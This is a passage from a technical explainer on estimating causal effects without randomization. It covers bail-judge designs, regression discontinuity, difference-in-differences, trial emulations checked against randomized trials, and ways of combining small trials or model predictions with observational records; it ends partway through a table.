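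The analyst checks the assignment by testing whether lenient and strict judges receive similar cases within the same court and period. This test covers only recorded features of the cases, as it would for any instrument.

These designs also help with the problem of selective labels, where an earlier decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. A bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where no one can observe whether a jailed defendant would have appeared for trial if released. Data on released defendants therefore contains no outcomes for the people whom judges considered too risky to release, and a model trained on it cannot learn from those cases.

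Suppose lenient and strict judges each receive 100 similar defendants at random.

| | Lenient judges | Strict judges |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 90 | 70 |
| Released and missed court | 18 | 10 |
| Jailed | 10 | 30 |

If the lenient judges had released everyone, between 18 and 28 of their defendants would have missed court, depending on how many of the 10 they jailed would have done so. Because defendants were assigned at random, the same range applies to the strict judges' defendants, apart from chance differences. Ten of the defendants the strict judges released missed court, so between 8 and 18 of the 30 they jailed would have done so, or 27% to 60%. Without data from the lenient judges, that range would be 0% to 100%. If the lenient judges would also release everyone the strict judges release, then 8 of the 20 defendants on whom they disagree missed court, or 40%. If a model were trained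 only on the strict judges' releases, the rate in its training data would be 14%.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that exclusion holds automatically here, because the decision and the true outcome determine what appears in the records. This is less clear for bail in practice, since judges also set the amount defendants lose if they don't return to court. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the data may give only a range for an algorithm's performance when judges see information that isn't in the records.

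### The bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared a machine-learning model with judges' bail decisions in New York City. Bail suits a predictive model unusually well because one potential outcome is certain. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so the judge only has to predict what the defendant would do if released.

The data covered 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date, the only risk that state law told judges to consider. The researchers trained decision trees on the released defendants' ages, charges and criminal records. The model had an AUC of only 0.71 on held-out cases, but it identified some very risky people. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants it placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court.

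This doesn't prove that the judges made mistakes, because they may have been willing to accept high risks to avoid jailing people. To find out, Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with stricter ones. Each case went to whichever judge was working that day, and lenient and strict judges received similar defendants within the same courthouse, month and day of the week. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer.

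The researchers started with the people whom the most lenient judges had released, then simulated jailing more of them in order of predicted risk. This method, which they call contraction, uses only known outcomes, because the records show whether each person missed a court appearance when free, and jail would have prevented any missed appearance.

| | Extra defendants jailed | Fall in missed appearances |
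|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth of judges | 6.6 points | 9.9% |
| Model, with the same extra jailing | 6.6 points | 20.1% |
| Model, with the same fall in missed appearances | 2.8 points | 9.9% |

The model would have chosen all the extra detainees from the riskiest 12% of defendants. The judges chose only a third of theirs from that group and the rest from throughout the risk distribution.

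The comparison could make the model look better than it is if the most lenient judges were unusually good at spotting signs of danger that aren't in the records. The people they released would then be safer than people with similar records released by other judges. But a model trained only on the lenient judges' releases also predicted outcomes accurately among the stricter judges' releases, which is evidence against this possibility.

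Contraction can only simulate jailing more people. The study's main result comes from another simulation, in which the model ranks all defendants and releases some whom judges had jailed. The researchers estimated these people's outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records. According to the journal version by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), the model could reduce missed appearances by 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by 41.9% without more missed appearances.

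These figures assume that judges had no useful private information about the people they jailed. The researchers also tried the extreme assumption that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court if released. The gains fell to 58% and 44% of their original size, leaving reductions of about 14% in missed appearances and 19% in jailing. The evidence that there are gains is therefore much stronger than the evidence for their size. The simulations also assume that judges would follow the model in every case.

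### What were the judges aiming at?

A model can beat judges at predicting missed appearances and still make worse decisions, if judges care about something else. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias. Judges might, for example, worry about violence, even though New York law barred them from considering it. But the model's ranking also reduced re-arrests by 11%, and re-arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13%, because the same defendants tended to be at high risk of all these outcomes.

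Black and Hispanic defendants made up 90.1% of those jailed under the model and 88.9% under the judges. Keeping the model to the judges' figure added almost no missed appearances. Matching the judges is a weak test of fairness, though, because *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) attributes about two thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in the city to discrimination. Kleinberg and colleagues also tested a stricter rule, under which neither group's share of the jail population could exceed its share of defendants, and the model still reduced missed appearances.

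The data did not include jobs or family circumstances, so the study had only indirect evidence on whether judges cared about these for their own sake. In a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, researchers gave risk-based guidelines to eight of 16 judges, chosen at random, and those eight changed their decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that judges who were already meeting their own aims would have ignored the guidelines. This argument is weak, because a recommendation can change a judge's incentives as well as her predictions. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases, possibly because judges expected less blame if a defendant they released committed a violent crime.

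In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) used the same records to test more directly whether any aims, combined with any private information, could explain a judge's choices. Suppose a judge releases people from one group who miss court 50% of the time, and jails people from another who would miss it at most 30% of the time. If she weighs the harms of jail and missed appearances the same way for both groups, no private information can justify both choices. The 30% limit comes from lenient judges, as in the example above.

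Between five and eight of the 25 judges with the most cases failed this test after a correction for multiple testing, depending on which characteristics the judges' aims were allowed to vary with. The clearest failures all involved defendants at the lowest or highest predicted risk. The other judges may also have made mistakes, but the ranges were too wide to reveal them.

The test depends on assumptions that limit what judges could be aiming for. Rambachan and Ludwig allow those aims to depend on the defendant's race and on either age or whether the charge was a felony. If judges were also reluctant, for reasons unrelated to risk, to jail married people, a judge could fail the test without having mispredicted anything. Replacing the judges who failed with a statistical rule did not always help. When the assumed harm of jailing someone who would have appeared in court was in a middle range,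 the rule's worst-case result was no better than the judges', and sometimes worse. New York changed its bail law in 2019, so neither study describes current practice.

### Cutoffs in a score

Organizations often act when a score crosses a line. A regression discontinuity design compares cases on either side of it. If cases with a score X of at least c receive the action, the effect at the cutoff is

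lim E[Y | X = x] as x falls to c, minus lim E[Y | X = x] as x rises to c.

Suppose a hospital treats only patients whose severity score is 50 or more. Recovery is 62% at a score of 48 and 61% at 49, so the trend predicts 60% at 50 without treatment. If 71% of patients with a score of 50 recover, the estimated effect is 11 points. A model's predicted effects for patients with scores near 50 should average about 11 points, but the comparison doesn't test its predictions at a score of 80. If reaching 50 only makes treatment more likely, the analyst divides the 11 points by the jump in the treatment rate.

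The design fails if someone can move cases across the cutoff. Doctors might record 50 instead of 49 for patients they especially want to treat, which would leave too many patients at 50 and too few at 49. Analysts look for such bunching, and for jumps at the cutoff in features the action can't have affected, such as age.

Comparing cases on either side of a cutoff can mislead even when nobody manipulates the score, as happened with birth weight. Doctors classify babies under 1,500 grams as having very low birth weight, and these babies may receive extra care. In 2010 Almond, Doyle, Kowalski and Williams compared newborns on either side of the line to measure the benefit of that care. But some hospitals weigh babies less precisely than others, so some weights are rounded. Barreca, Guldi and colleagues, in *Running and Jumping Variables in RD Designs*, found that American records from 1983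 to 2002 were most precise for the children of white and highly educated mothers. Less healthy babies were therefore over-represented at round numbers, including 1,500 grams.

Suppose extra care for babies under 1,500 grams has no effect, and mortality is 5% in hospitals that record exact weights and 8% in hospitals that round to the nearest 100 grams. Babies recorded just below 1,500 grams all come from hospitals that record exact weights, so their mortality is 5%. If 80% of babies recorded at exactly 1,500 grams come from hospitals that round, their mortality is 7.4%, and the extra care appears to save 2.4 babies in every 100. The same gap would appear at 1,400 or 1,600 grams, where no rule changes, so an analyst can detect the problem by repeating the comparison at those weights.

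Another check is to drop the cases closest to the line. *Saving Babies?* (Barreca, Guldi and colleagues, 2011) did this, and the estimated effect on mortality changed greatly, which weakened confidence in the original result. *The Role of Hospital Heterogeneity in Measuring Marginal Returns to Medical Care* (2011) is the original authors' reply. *Heaping-Induced Bias in Regression-Discontinuity Designs* (Barreca, Lindo and Waddell, 2016) later used simulations to show that the usual checks may miss this kind of bias.

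### An algorithm's rule as an experiment

Cutoffs and lotteries are both special cases of an idea in *Algorithm is Experiment* (Narita and Yata, 2021). An algorithm that recommends actions can use only its recorded inputs, so unlike a doctor, it cannot react to how ill a patient looks unless that is one of them. Among cases with the same inputs, its recommendations are therefore unrelated to any hidden confounder.

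A deterministic algorithm always makes the same recommendation for the same inputs, so there are no cases with identical inputs but different recommendations to compare. Narita and Yata therefore use cases with almost equal inputs. Let A(x) be the probability that the algorithm recommends the action for inputs x. The approximate propensity score is the limit of the average of A over a ball around x as the ball shrinks to a point. Inside a region where the algorithm always recommends the action, the score is 1. On a smooth border between "always" and "never" it is 0.5, and on a smooth border between "never" and a region where the algorithm flips a fair coin it is 0.25. The effect of a recommendation can be estimated from the data wherever the score is strictly between 0 and 1, provided that average outcomes change smoothly across the borders.

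The borders may be very complicated in a machine-learning model, but an analyst doesn't need to find them. For each case, the analyst creates many versions of the inputs with small random changes, runs the algorithm on each version and averages the recommendations. The analyst then drops cases with an average of 0 or 1 and uses two-stage least squares on the rest, with the original recommendation as the instrument and the average as a control variable. This requires a copy of the algorithm as it was when it made the decisions, so a company that wants to learn from those decisions should keep old versions of the algorithm as well as logs.

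Narita and Yata applied the method to covid-19 relief funding that the US government allocated to hospitals by a formula. Qualifying raised a hospital's funding by about $14 million on average.

| Method | Change in covid-19 patients per extra $1 million |
|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 5.58 more |
| Eligibility as an instrument, without controls | 3.25 more |
| Eligibility as an instrument, controlling for the approximate propensity score | 1.03 to 4.08 fewer |

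They conclude that the funding had little or no effect on the number of patients, and that the first two methods mostly picked up differences between the hospitals that qualified and those that didn't. No randomized trial exists to confirm this. The result applies to hospitals near the edge of eligibility, and the money might have done more for those in the greatest need.

### Staggered roll-outs

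When an action reaches some places before others, analysts can use difference-in-differences to estimate its effect. Suppose City Hospital introduces a treatment in 2024 and its recovery rate rises from 60% to 70%. At County Hospital, which doesn't have the treatment yet, the rate rises from 50% to 54%. The estimated effect is 10 − 4 = 6 percentage points. This estimate relies on the parallel trends assumption, which here means that City's recovery rate would also have risen by 4 points without the treatment. The hospitals don't have to be alike in other ways.

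Analysts check whether the gap between the hospitals was steady in earlier years. *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (Bach, Klaassen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a plausibility check rather than a proper test, because the assumption is about what would have happened after 2024. Even if the gap was steady, City may have adopted the treatment because it was already planning other improvements. The check also often lacks the statistical power to detect a real difference in trends, and studying only the cases that pass can introduce bias.

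A further problem arises when County adopts the treatment in 2025. Suppose the effect at City grows from 6 to 12 points that year, the effect at County is 6 points, and nothing else changes. Both hospitals improve by 6 points, so comparing their improvements gives an estimated effect of zero. The traditional regression for staggered roll-outs includes such comparisons. Newer methods avoid them by estimating a separate effect for each group of adopters in each period, comparing each group only with places without the treatment.

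A roll-out measures an action's average effect in the places that adopted it, which may be the places that expected to benefit most. A roll-out in only a few places gives little more than that one average, so testing whether a model can predict where an action works best requires many roll-outs.

Sensitivity analysis can show how much an estimate depends on parallel trends. One approach assumes that the trends diverged no more after the change than they did before it. If the gap between City and County had moved by up to 2 points a year before 2024, the effect in 2024 would be between 4 and 8 points. The trends would have to diverge three times as much as they ever had before to reduce the effect to zero. Bach and colleagues instead calculate how strongly an omitted confounder would have to predict both adoption and the change in outcomes to overturn the result.

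## How close do estimates without randomization come to randomized results?

Researchers can test methods that don't need randomization by estimating the same effect twice, once from a randomized experiment and once without using the randomization. The best-known comparisons are in job training, online advertising and medicine.

### Job training

The economist Robert LaLonde published the classic comparison in 1986. He used data from the National Supported Work programme, which in the 1970s had randomly assigned training places among people with very poor job prospects, such as school dropouts and people with criminal records. LaLonde kept the trainees but replaced the randomized control group with people from two national surveys. He then used the regression methods of the time to adjust for characteristics such as age, education and past earnings.

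The experiment showed that training raised earnings in 1978 by about $886 for men and $851 for women. Estimates that used the survey groups for comparison were often large and negative, and they varied widely between methods. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, review LaLonde's work and the four decades of research that followed. They note that tests of how well each model fitted the data did little to help him find the right answer.

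One problem was that the groups barely overlapped. Men in the experiment had earned about $3,000 in 1975, compared with $14,000 in one survey and $19,000 in the other. A regression therefore had to extrapolate from people who had earned far more.

In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reanalysed a subset of the men, for whom they had two years of past earnings. They used propensity scores to compare trainees only with similar survey respondents, and their estimates came close to the experimental figure for this subset, $1,794. They concluded that their methods had succeeded where LaLonde's had failed. The subset became a standard test for new methods.

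Imbens and Xu applied nine adjustment methods to the data, from simple regression to doubly robust machine learning. They also trimmed the data by removing people with no close counterpart in the other group.

| Source of the comparison group | Estimate from the experiment | Estimates using the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey | $1,794 | All positive, several close to $1,794 |
| The same survey, trimmed | $1,911 | Close together, around $1,911 |
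| Panel Study of Income Dynamics | $1,794 | From $4 to $2,420 |
| The same survey, trimmed | $306 | Closer together, but all negative |

The experimental figure changes because trimming also removes some trainees. After trimming, the methods gave similar answers, so overlap mattered more than the choice of method. Trimming also reduces precision little. Keeping just 185 of the nearly 16,000 people in the larger survey would raise the standard error by only about 40%, because most of the noise comes from the 185 trainees.

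But methods that agree with one another can all be wrong, as the last row of the table suggests, although those estimates are too imprecise to be sure. Imbens and Xu therefore ran a placebo test, estimating the training's "effect" on earnings in 1975, which must be zero because the training had not yet begun. With either survey, every method found a large negative effect, even after trimming. So there is no good evidence that the recorded features capture all the important differences between trainees and survey respondents. The main estimates could still be unbiased, because they also adjust for 1975 earnings.

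The close match to $1,794 may therefore be luck. In LaLonde's original sample of men, modern methods gave mostly negative estimates, and Imbens and Xu call the successful combination of subset and survey an outlier. The $1,794 target is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval is $479 to $3,110 (Wang, Miao and Sun, 2019, *A Python Library for Empirical Calibration*), so an estimate within $100 of it is not clearly better than one that misses by $500.

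Estimates of who benefits were much less accurate than estimates of the average. A causal forest trained on the experiment estimated effects ranging from −$236 to $3,817 across trainees. With the larger survey as the comparison group, the range was −$5,667 to $7,102, and more than a quarter of trainees appeared to lose from the training, even though the estimated average was nearly right. After trimming, the two sets of estimates roughly agreed, but the survey-based range was still about twice as wide. A model that has to predict effects for individuals therefore needs a stricter test than matching the average.

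### Advertising on Facebook

LaLonde had a few hundred trainees, a handful of features and a comparison group from a different population. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) used 663 large advertising experiments at Facebook. Its comparison groups came from the same population as the treated users, and it had more than 5,000 features describing the users and experiments.

In each experiment, Facebook randomly chose which users could see the advertisement. An earlier version by Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) describes the procedure in detail. The researchers set aside the control group, to imitate an advertiser who had not run an experiment, and compared users who saw the advertisement with users who could have seen it but didn't, for example because they rarely visited Facebook or another advertiser won the auction for the space. The features included age, interests,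 recent activity, past purchases and Facebook's own prediction of how likely the user was to respond.

The researchers measured lift, the percentage increase in actions such as purchases over what the same users would have done without the advertisement. The table shows the results for double machine learning, a version of the doubly robust method that used neural networks to predict both who would see the advertisement and who would act.

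| Outcome | Median lift in the experiments | Median error without randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 28% | 115 percentage points |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 19% | 107 percentage points |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 6% | 62 percentage points |

For example, suppose 1% of the users who see an advertisement would have bought the product anyway, and the advertisement raises this to 1.06%, a lift of 6%. If only 0.63% of seemingly identical users who don't see it buy the product, the estimated lift is 68%, which is 62 percentage points too high and about eleven times the true lift.

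Adjustment removed some of the bias. In the earlier version, double machine learning at least halved the error of a raw comparison in more than half of the cases, but increased the error in about a fifth. Propensity-score matching overestimated the lift by even more on average.

Gordon and colleagues think the errors come mainly from the data rather than the models. People who spend more time online are more likely both to see an advertisement and to buy things. Facebook also updates its predictions about each user throughout a campaign and uses them in every auction. It doesn't store the information as it stood at each auction, so an analyst can't fully reconstruct why one user saw the advertisement and another did not. Running experiments is often cheaper than storing that information would be.

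### Drug trials and health records

Medical researchers have had more success with target trial emulation. They write the protocol of the randomized trial that would answer their question, including who is eligible, which treatments to compare, when follow-up starts and what counts as an outcome. They then follow that protocol as closely as existing records allow and adjust for recorded confounders.

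The protocol prevents errors that have nothing to do with doctors' reasons for choosing a treatment. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026) describe such design-related biases as common but often overlooked. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die within six months of diagnosis. Half of the 900 survivors then start a drug that has no effect, and 10% of each half die in the next six months. If an analyst counts deaths from diagnosis, 10% of those who took the drug died, compared with 26% of the others, because the 100 patients who died before they could start it are counted among the others. This error is called immortal time bias. Counting deaths from six months for everyone gives the correct answer, 10% in both groups.

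The RCT-DUPLICATE project, funded by the US Food and Drug Administration, emulated 32 drug trials using American insurance claims. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the results. The team registered each protocol before comparing outcomes and matched patients on more than 100 characteristics. Nearly all the results are hazard ratios, which compare how often an event such as a heart attack occurs over time under two treatments. A ratio below 1 means fewer events with the drug under study.

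A later, broader review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2026), collected 106 pairs of trials and emulations from 49 studies, including most of the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs.

| | Pairs | Correlation with trial results | Difference small enough to be chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCT-DUPLICATE, all | 32 | 0.82 | 75% |
| RCT-DUPLICATE, close copies of the trial's design | 16 | 0.93 | 88% |
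| RCT-DUPLICATE, the rest | 16 | 0.53 | 69% |
| *BMJ* review, all | 106 | 0.58 | 79% |
| *BMJ* review, close copies | 62 | 0.83 | 87% |

These correlations make the agreement look better than it is. Removing one or two unusual trials from RCT-DUPLICATE gave correlations from 0.44 to 0.86. One trial of a drug to prevent blood clots had a far larger effect than the others (a hazard ratio of 0.25), and without it the correlation falls to about 0.5.

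The size of the errors is more informative. For the 29 trials with a single pooled hazard ratio, the emulation differed from the trial by a median of about 31% before adjustment and 13% after it. Adjustment helped, but the median effect in the trials was only about 19% on the same scale. Some of the remaining 13% is due to chance, since both estimates are noisy.

Some of the disagreement arises because the trial and the emulation estimate different effects. In IMPACT, a trial of inhaled drugs for chronic lung disease, patients had to stop their existing treatment when they joined, which can make the disease flare up. Patients in ordinary care don't switch this way. The trial found a hazard ratio of 0.85 and the emulation 1.13, the largest disagreement in the project relative to its uncertainty.

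*Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials* (Heyard, Held and colleagues, 2023) examined 29 of the pairs for such mismatches. In its model, three mismatches accounted for nearly all the disagreement beyond chance: patients had to stop an existing treatment, treatment began in hospital (where insurance claims don't record drugs), or the drug took a long time to work and patients in ordinary care stopped taking it too soon. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers chose the three from ten candidates using only 29 pairs, so it may partly reflect noise. In the *BMJ* review, a similar model explained only about 10% of the variation.

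### Why medicine does better than advertising

Many drug studies compare patients starting one drug with patients starting another for the same disease. Both groups have seen a doctor and need treatment, so they are fairly similar. The Facebook study had to compare people who saw an advertisement with people who didn't, which is more like comparing patients who take a drug with those who take nothing.

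Three diabetes trials in RCT-DUPLICATE show how estimates without randomization can go wrong when there is no good comparison drug. Each trial tested a drug against a placebo and found almost no effect on cardiovascular events, with hazard ratios of 1.02, 0.98 and 1.00. Because insurance records contain no placebos, the team used patients starting a much cheaper, older type of drug as the comparison group. The emulations suggested that the tested drugs reduced cardiovascular events, with hazard ratios of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.81 and confidence intervals that all excluded 1. Wang and Schneeweiss had expected some bias because richer patients are more likely to get the expensive drug and claims contain little information about wealth.

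Researchers also know more about why doctors prescribe a drug than about why an auction shows an advertisement. Doctors base prescriptions largely on diagnoses, earlier treatments and hospital stays, many of which appear in insurance claims.

Larger effects may also be part of the explanation, since a given bias matters less when the effect is large, but they can't be the main reason. The median drug effect of 19% is about three times the median lift in purchases, yet it is no larger than the lift for adding items to a basket, where the Facebook estimates were also far off.

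Part of medicine's advantage comes from the choice of trials. The Facebook experiments were a random sample of large experiments in the United States. RCT-DUPLICATE accepted a trial only if insurance claims recorded its treatments, outcomes and main confounders, matching made the groups similar, and there were enough patients. Its results therefore apply to the questions that health records are best suited to answer.

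### Relying on an emulation when there is no trial

In the *BMJ* review, the emulations agreed with the trials on average. The pooled ratio of their estimates to the trials' was 0.97 (confidence interval 0.92 to 1.03). But errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, and in 17% of pairs the two estimates differed by a factor of more than about 1.4. *Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions* (Salcher-Konrad, 2024) also found no average difference, but errors in both directions. Among older studies, which mostly did not try to copy a trial, *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* found differences of more than about 1.4-fold in 43% of comparisons.

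A decision-maker needs to know how far a single estimate might be from the truth. In RCT-DUPLICATE, 95% of differences between emulation and trial results should fall between about −0.38 and 0.39 on the logarithmic scale. If a new emulation gives a hazard ratio of 0.80, a trial of the same drug could plausibly give anything from 0.55, a large benefit, to 1.18, a moderate harm. This range reflects both chance variation in the trial and bias in the emulation.

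Copying a trial's design closely reduces the risk of error but doesn't remove it. ONTARGET, a trial of blood-pressure drugs, found a hazard ratio of 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.09). A nonrandomized emulation that counted as a close copy found 0.83 (0.77 to 0.90). Without the trial, the emulation would have looked like precise evidence of a benefit.

The researchers also usually knew the trial's result in advance. All the emulations in the *BMJ* review came after the trials were published, and only 35% of the studies had a public protocol, so some researchers may have adjusted their analysis until it matched the trial, or left failures unpublished. This is less likely in RCT-DUPLICATE, which registered its protocols. Its team also completed two emulations before the trials reported, and both agreed with the results, but one of those trials had a confidence interval from 0.59 to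 2.79, which almost any prediction would have matched. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 16 observational studies that appeared before the corresponding trials. Those studies, which were not emulations, markedly overestimated the treatments' benefits.

Most emulations have no trial to check them against, so nobody can find out whether the design was close enough by comparing results. Of the 541 papers that the *BMJ* review excluded after a full reading, 446 emulated hypothetical trials. Workshop slides from Duke University (2022) describe emulating a hypothetical trial as a fundamentally different task from emulating a known one.

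Researchers can still run placebo tests, but these are less reliable than they appear in the job-training example. RCT-DUPLICATE checked 35 outcomes for which the right answer was already known, and 83% came out as expected. Five of the six emulations that failed a check still agreed well with their trials. The emulation of IMPACT passed its check but disagreed with its trial more than any other emulation did. Even a small trial of the new question would be a more direct test, and researchers can combine its data with the records to correct some of the bias.

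## Can a small experiment or simulated data make up for missing randomization?

Hospital records are plentiful but confounded, while trials are often too small, or admit too narrow a range of patients, to show how an effect varies between patients. Several methods therefore combine the two, using records for detail and a trial to correct the bias. Causal foundation models instead learn from simulations, where the effect of every action is known.

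### Experimental grounding

Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018), in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, measure the bias in the records where they overlap with a trial, then extend the correction to people outside the trial. They first estimate effects from the records with any standard method, such as a causal forest. The estimate, ω̂(x), is the apparent effect among cases with features x, and hidden confounders may bias it.

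The second step uses the trial. Each participant's transformed outcome Y* equals the true effect on average, so the gap between Y* and ω̂(X) is on average the correction that the records need. Kallus and colleagues fit a linear function to these gaps by minimizing

Σ [ Y*ᵢ − ω̂(Xᵢ) − θ·Xᵢ ]²

over the trial participants, and add it to the first estimate:

τ̂(x) = ω̂(x) + θ̂·x.

Suppose a hospital has records on patients of all ages, but its trial enrolled nobody over 60.

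| Age | Apparent effect in the records | Effect in the trial | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 points | 10 points | +8 |
| 60 | −4 points | 12 points | +16 |
| 80 | −6 points | Unknown | +24, by extrapolation |

The corrected effect at age 80 is −6 + 24, or 18 points. Extending the trial's results in a straight line would give 14 points and ignore the records' data on older patients. Another common method, reweighting the trial to resemble the hospital's population, cannot work here because no participant is old enough to receive the extra weight.

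The method assumes that the bias follows the same straight line outside the trial. If doctors' selection of patients stops changing with age at 60, the right correction at 80 is still 16 points and the true effect is 10. The trial data would be the same in either case. But the straight-line assumption is weaker than the usual assumption of no hidden confounding, which requires the correction to be zero everywhere. The method also assumes that people with the same recorded features respond to the treatment in the same way inside and outside the trial.

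Kallus and colleagues tested the method on a Tennessee experiment that began in 1985 and randomly assigned pupils to classes of 13 to 17 or 22 to 25. They used first-grade test scores for 4,218 pupils. To stand in for a small trial, they took a random 10% to 50% of the pupils at rural and inner-city schools. To stand in for confounded records, they took the other pupils, including those at urban and suburban schools, but deleted the higher-scoring half of the pupils in small classes, which made small classes look worse than they were.

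On held-out pupils, the two-step method consistently predicted effects more accurately than models trained on either source alone. But deleting high scorers lowers the average in small classes for almost every kind of pupil, and a linear correction can easily undo such a widespread shift. The test therefore shows little about how well the method would correct a more complicated bias.

Hatt, Berrevoets and colleagues (2022) argue that a correction linear in the recorded features is too restrictive in *Combining Observational and Randomized Data for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*. Their method, CorNet, first trains a neural network on the records to learn a representation, a smaller set of features computed from the original ones. It then uses the trial to fit the parts of the model that differ between the two sources. The bias can be a complicated function of, say, age and blood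 pressure, as long as it is a simple function of the learned features.

They prove that the error depends on the number of records, on how much the trial's participants differ from the target population, and on how complicated the bias is. Combining the sources helps most when the trial is small and its participants are unusual. They also report that CorNet does better than existing methods on data from several real experiments. But its theory assumes that every kind of patient has some chance of being in the trial, so it would not cover the example with nobody over 60.

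### Refuting a model is easier than validating it

Even if a small trial agrees with the corrected records, the predictions may be wrong for some kinds of patient. *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2025) proves that no trial can rule this out without further assumptions.

A model passes a falsification test unless there is evidence that its errors exceed some limit. To pass an equivalence test, it needs evidence that its errors are within the limit everywhere. Regulators use equivalence tests to approve generic drugs, because a failure to find a difference could mean that the study was too small. According to the theorem, an equivalence test that approves bad models at most 5% of the time also approves good ones at most 5% of the time.

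A model can make a large error for a group so small that a trial is unlikely to include anyone from it. Suppose one model predicts everyone's effect correctly, and another is wrong by 50 points for one person in 100,000 and correct for everyone else. A trial of 1,000 people has only a 1% chance of including anyone from that group, so a test that approves the flawed model at most 5% of the time can approve the perfect one at most about 6% of the time. Making the group smaller brings this limit arbitrarily close to 5%, and the same argument works for a trial of any size.

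A trial can still reveal errors that affect many people. In the age example, the treatment appears from the records to harm 60-year-olds, and a reasonably large trial would refute this. Fawkes and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about sensitivity analysis. A trial can establish a minimum strength for the hidden confounding, but not a useful maximum, so an analyst can't use it to decide how strong a confounder to allow for.

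Despite the theorem, a trial can still confirm averages, both overall and in large groups such as the bins of a calibration table, because an error of 50 points in one person per 100,000 changes the average effect by only 0.0005 points. The theorem applies wherever the predictions came from, so a causal forest trained on the trial itself is just as hard to validate for every kind of case.

Assuming that the bias changes smoothly between similar people rules out such hidden errors. Fawkes and colleagues model the correction as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves in which nearby points usually have similar values. The analyst chooses how quickly the curves can change. The method returns a correction with an interval that widens for people unlike those in the trial. For people very different from those in the trial, the estimated correction returns to zero, so an analyst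 should pay more attention to the interval than to the estimate.

In simulations, the method predicted effects more accurately than two other Gaussian-process methods. But its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 79% of the time in one simulation and 83% in another, even though the researchers generated the bias from a Gaussian process, as the method assumes. The paper also derives wider bounds that hold for everyone at once with high probability if the smoothness assumption is right, which the trial can't confirm either.

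### Prediction-powered inference

A more modest goal is to estimate a trial's average effect more precisely. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this with predictions from a model that may be biased. Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, explain how it applies to trials. Let m(1) and m(0) be the model's predictions of a participant's outcome with and without the treatment. The estimate is

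τ̂ = (Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀) + [m̄(1) − m̄₁(1)] − [m̄(0) − m̄₀(0)],

where Ȳ₁ and Ȳ₀ are the average outcomes in the two arms, m̄(1) is the average prediction over all participants, and m̄₁(1) is the average over the treated only. The terms m̄(0) and m̄₀(0) are the same averages for the untreated outcome, over everyone and over the untreated.

Suppose that 72% of treated patients recover and 53% of untreated ones do, a difference of 19 points, but that the treated group happened to be slightly healthier at the start. The model predicts 62% recovery with treatment for the treated group and 60% for all participants, so the treated figure falls by 2 points to 70%. It predicts 48% recovery without treatment for the untreated group and 50% for all participants, so the untreated figure rises by 2 points to 55%. The adjusted effect is 15 points. The model's own predicted effect, 60 − 50 = 10 points, is wrong,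 but this causes no bias because random assignment makes both adjustments zero on average.

This is the doubly robust estimate with known propensities, with the model's predictions in place of a fitted outcome model. Poor predictions add noise to the estimate. If the predictions vary as much as the outcomes and have a correlation of ρ with them in each arm, the estimate's variance is 2(1 − ρ) times that of the plain difference. The variance is therefore 40% lower at a correlation of 0.7 and 40% higher at 0.3.

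Arbour and colleagues recommend multiplying each bracket by the slope from regressing the outcome on the prediction within that arm of the trial. The variance then becomes 1 − ρ² times that of the plain difference, so useless predictions do no harm except in very small samples. Including the prediction as a control variable in a regression gives the same result, and later versions of prediction-powered inference make similar adjustments.

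They tried this with GPT-5.4 in two survey experiments on whether people accept a default option. The true effects were about 4 points for organ donation and 25 points for green energy. When the researchers filled in each participant's missing outcome with the model's prediction, without correction, they estimated effects of −28 and −20 points. The unscaled formula removed this bias but increased the variance by 36% and 8%. The scaled version reduced the variance by 2% and 14%.

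In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small and much older model. When they asked it directly which defendants would reoffend, it predicted that none would. So they showed it pairs of cases, asked which was more likely to have the outcome, and counted how often it chose each case. The table shows the gains in both papers as the percentage of extra participants that would have given the same precision.

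| Experiment | Sample | Equivalent extra participants | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free access to papers in the journal *Science* and their citations | 393 | Almost 50% | Lowe and colleagues |
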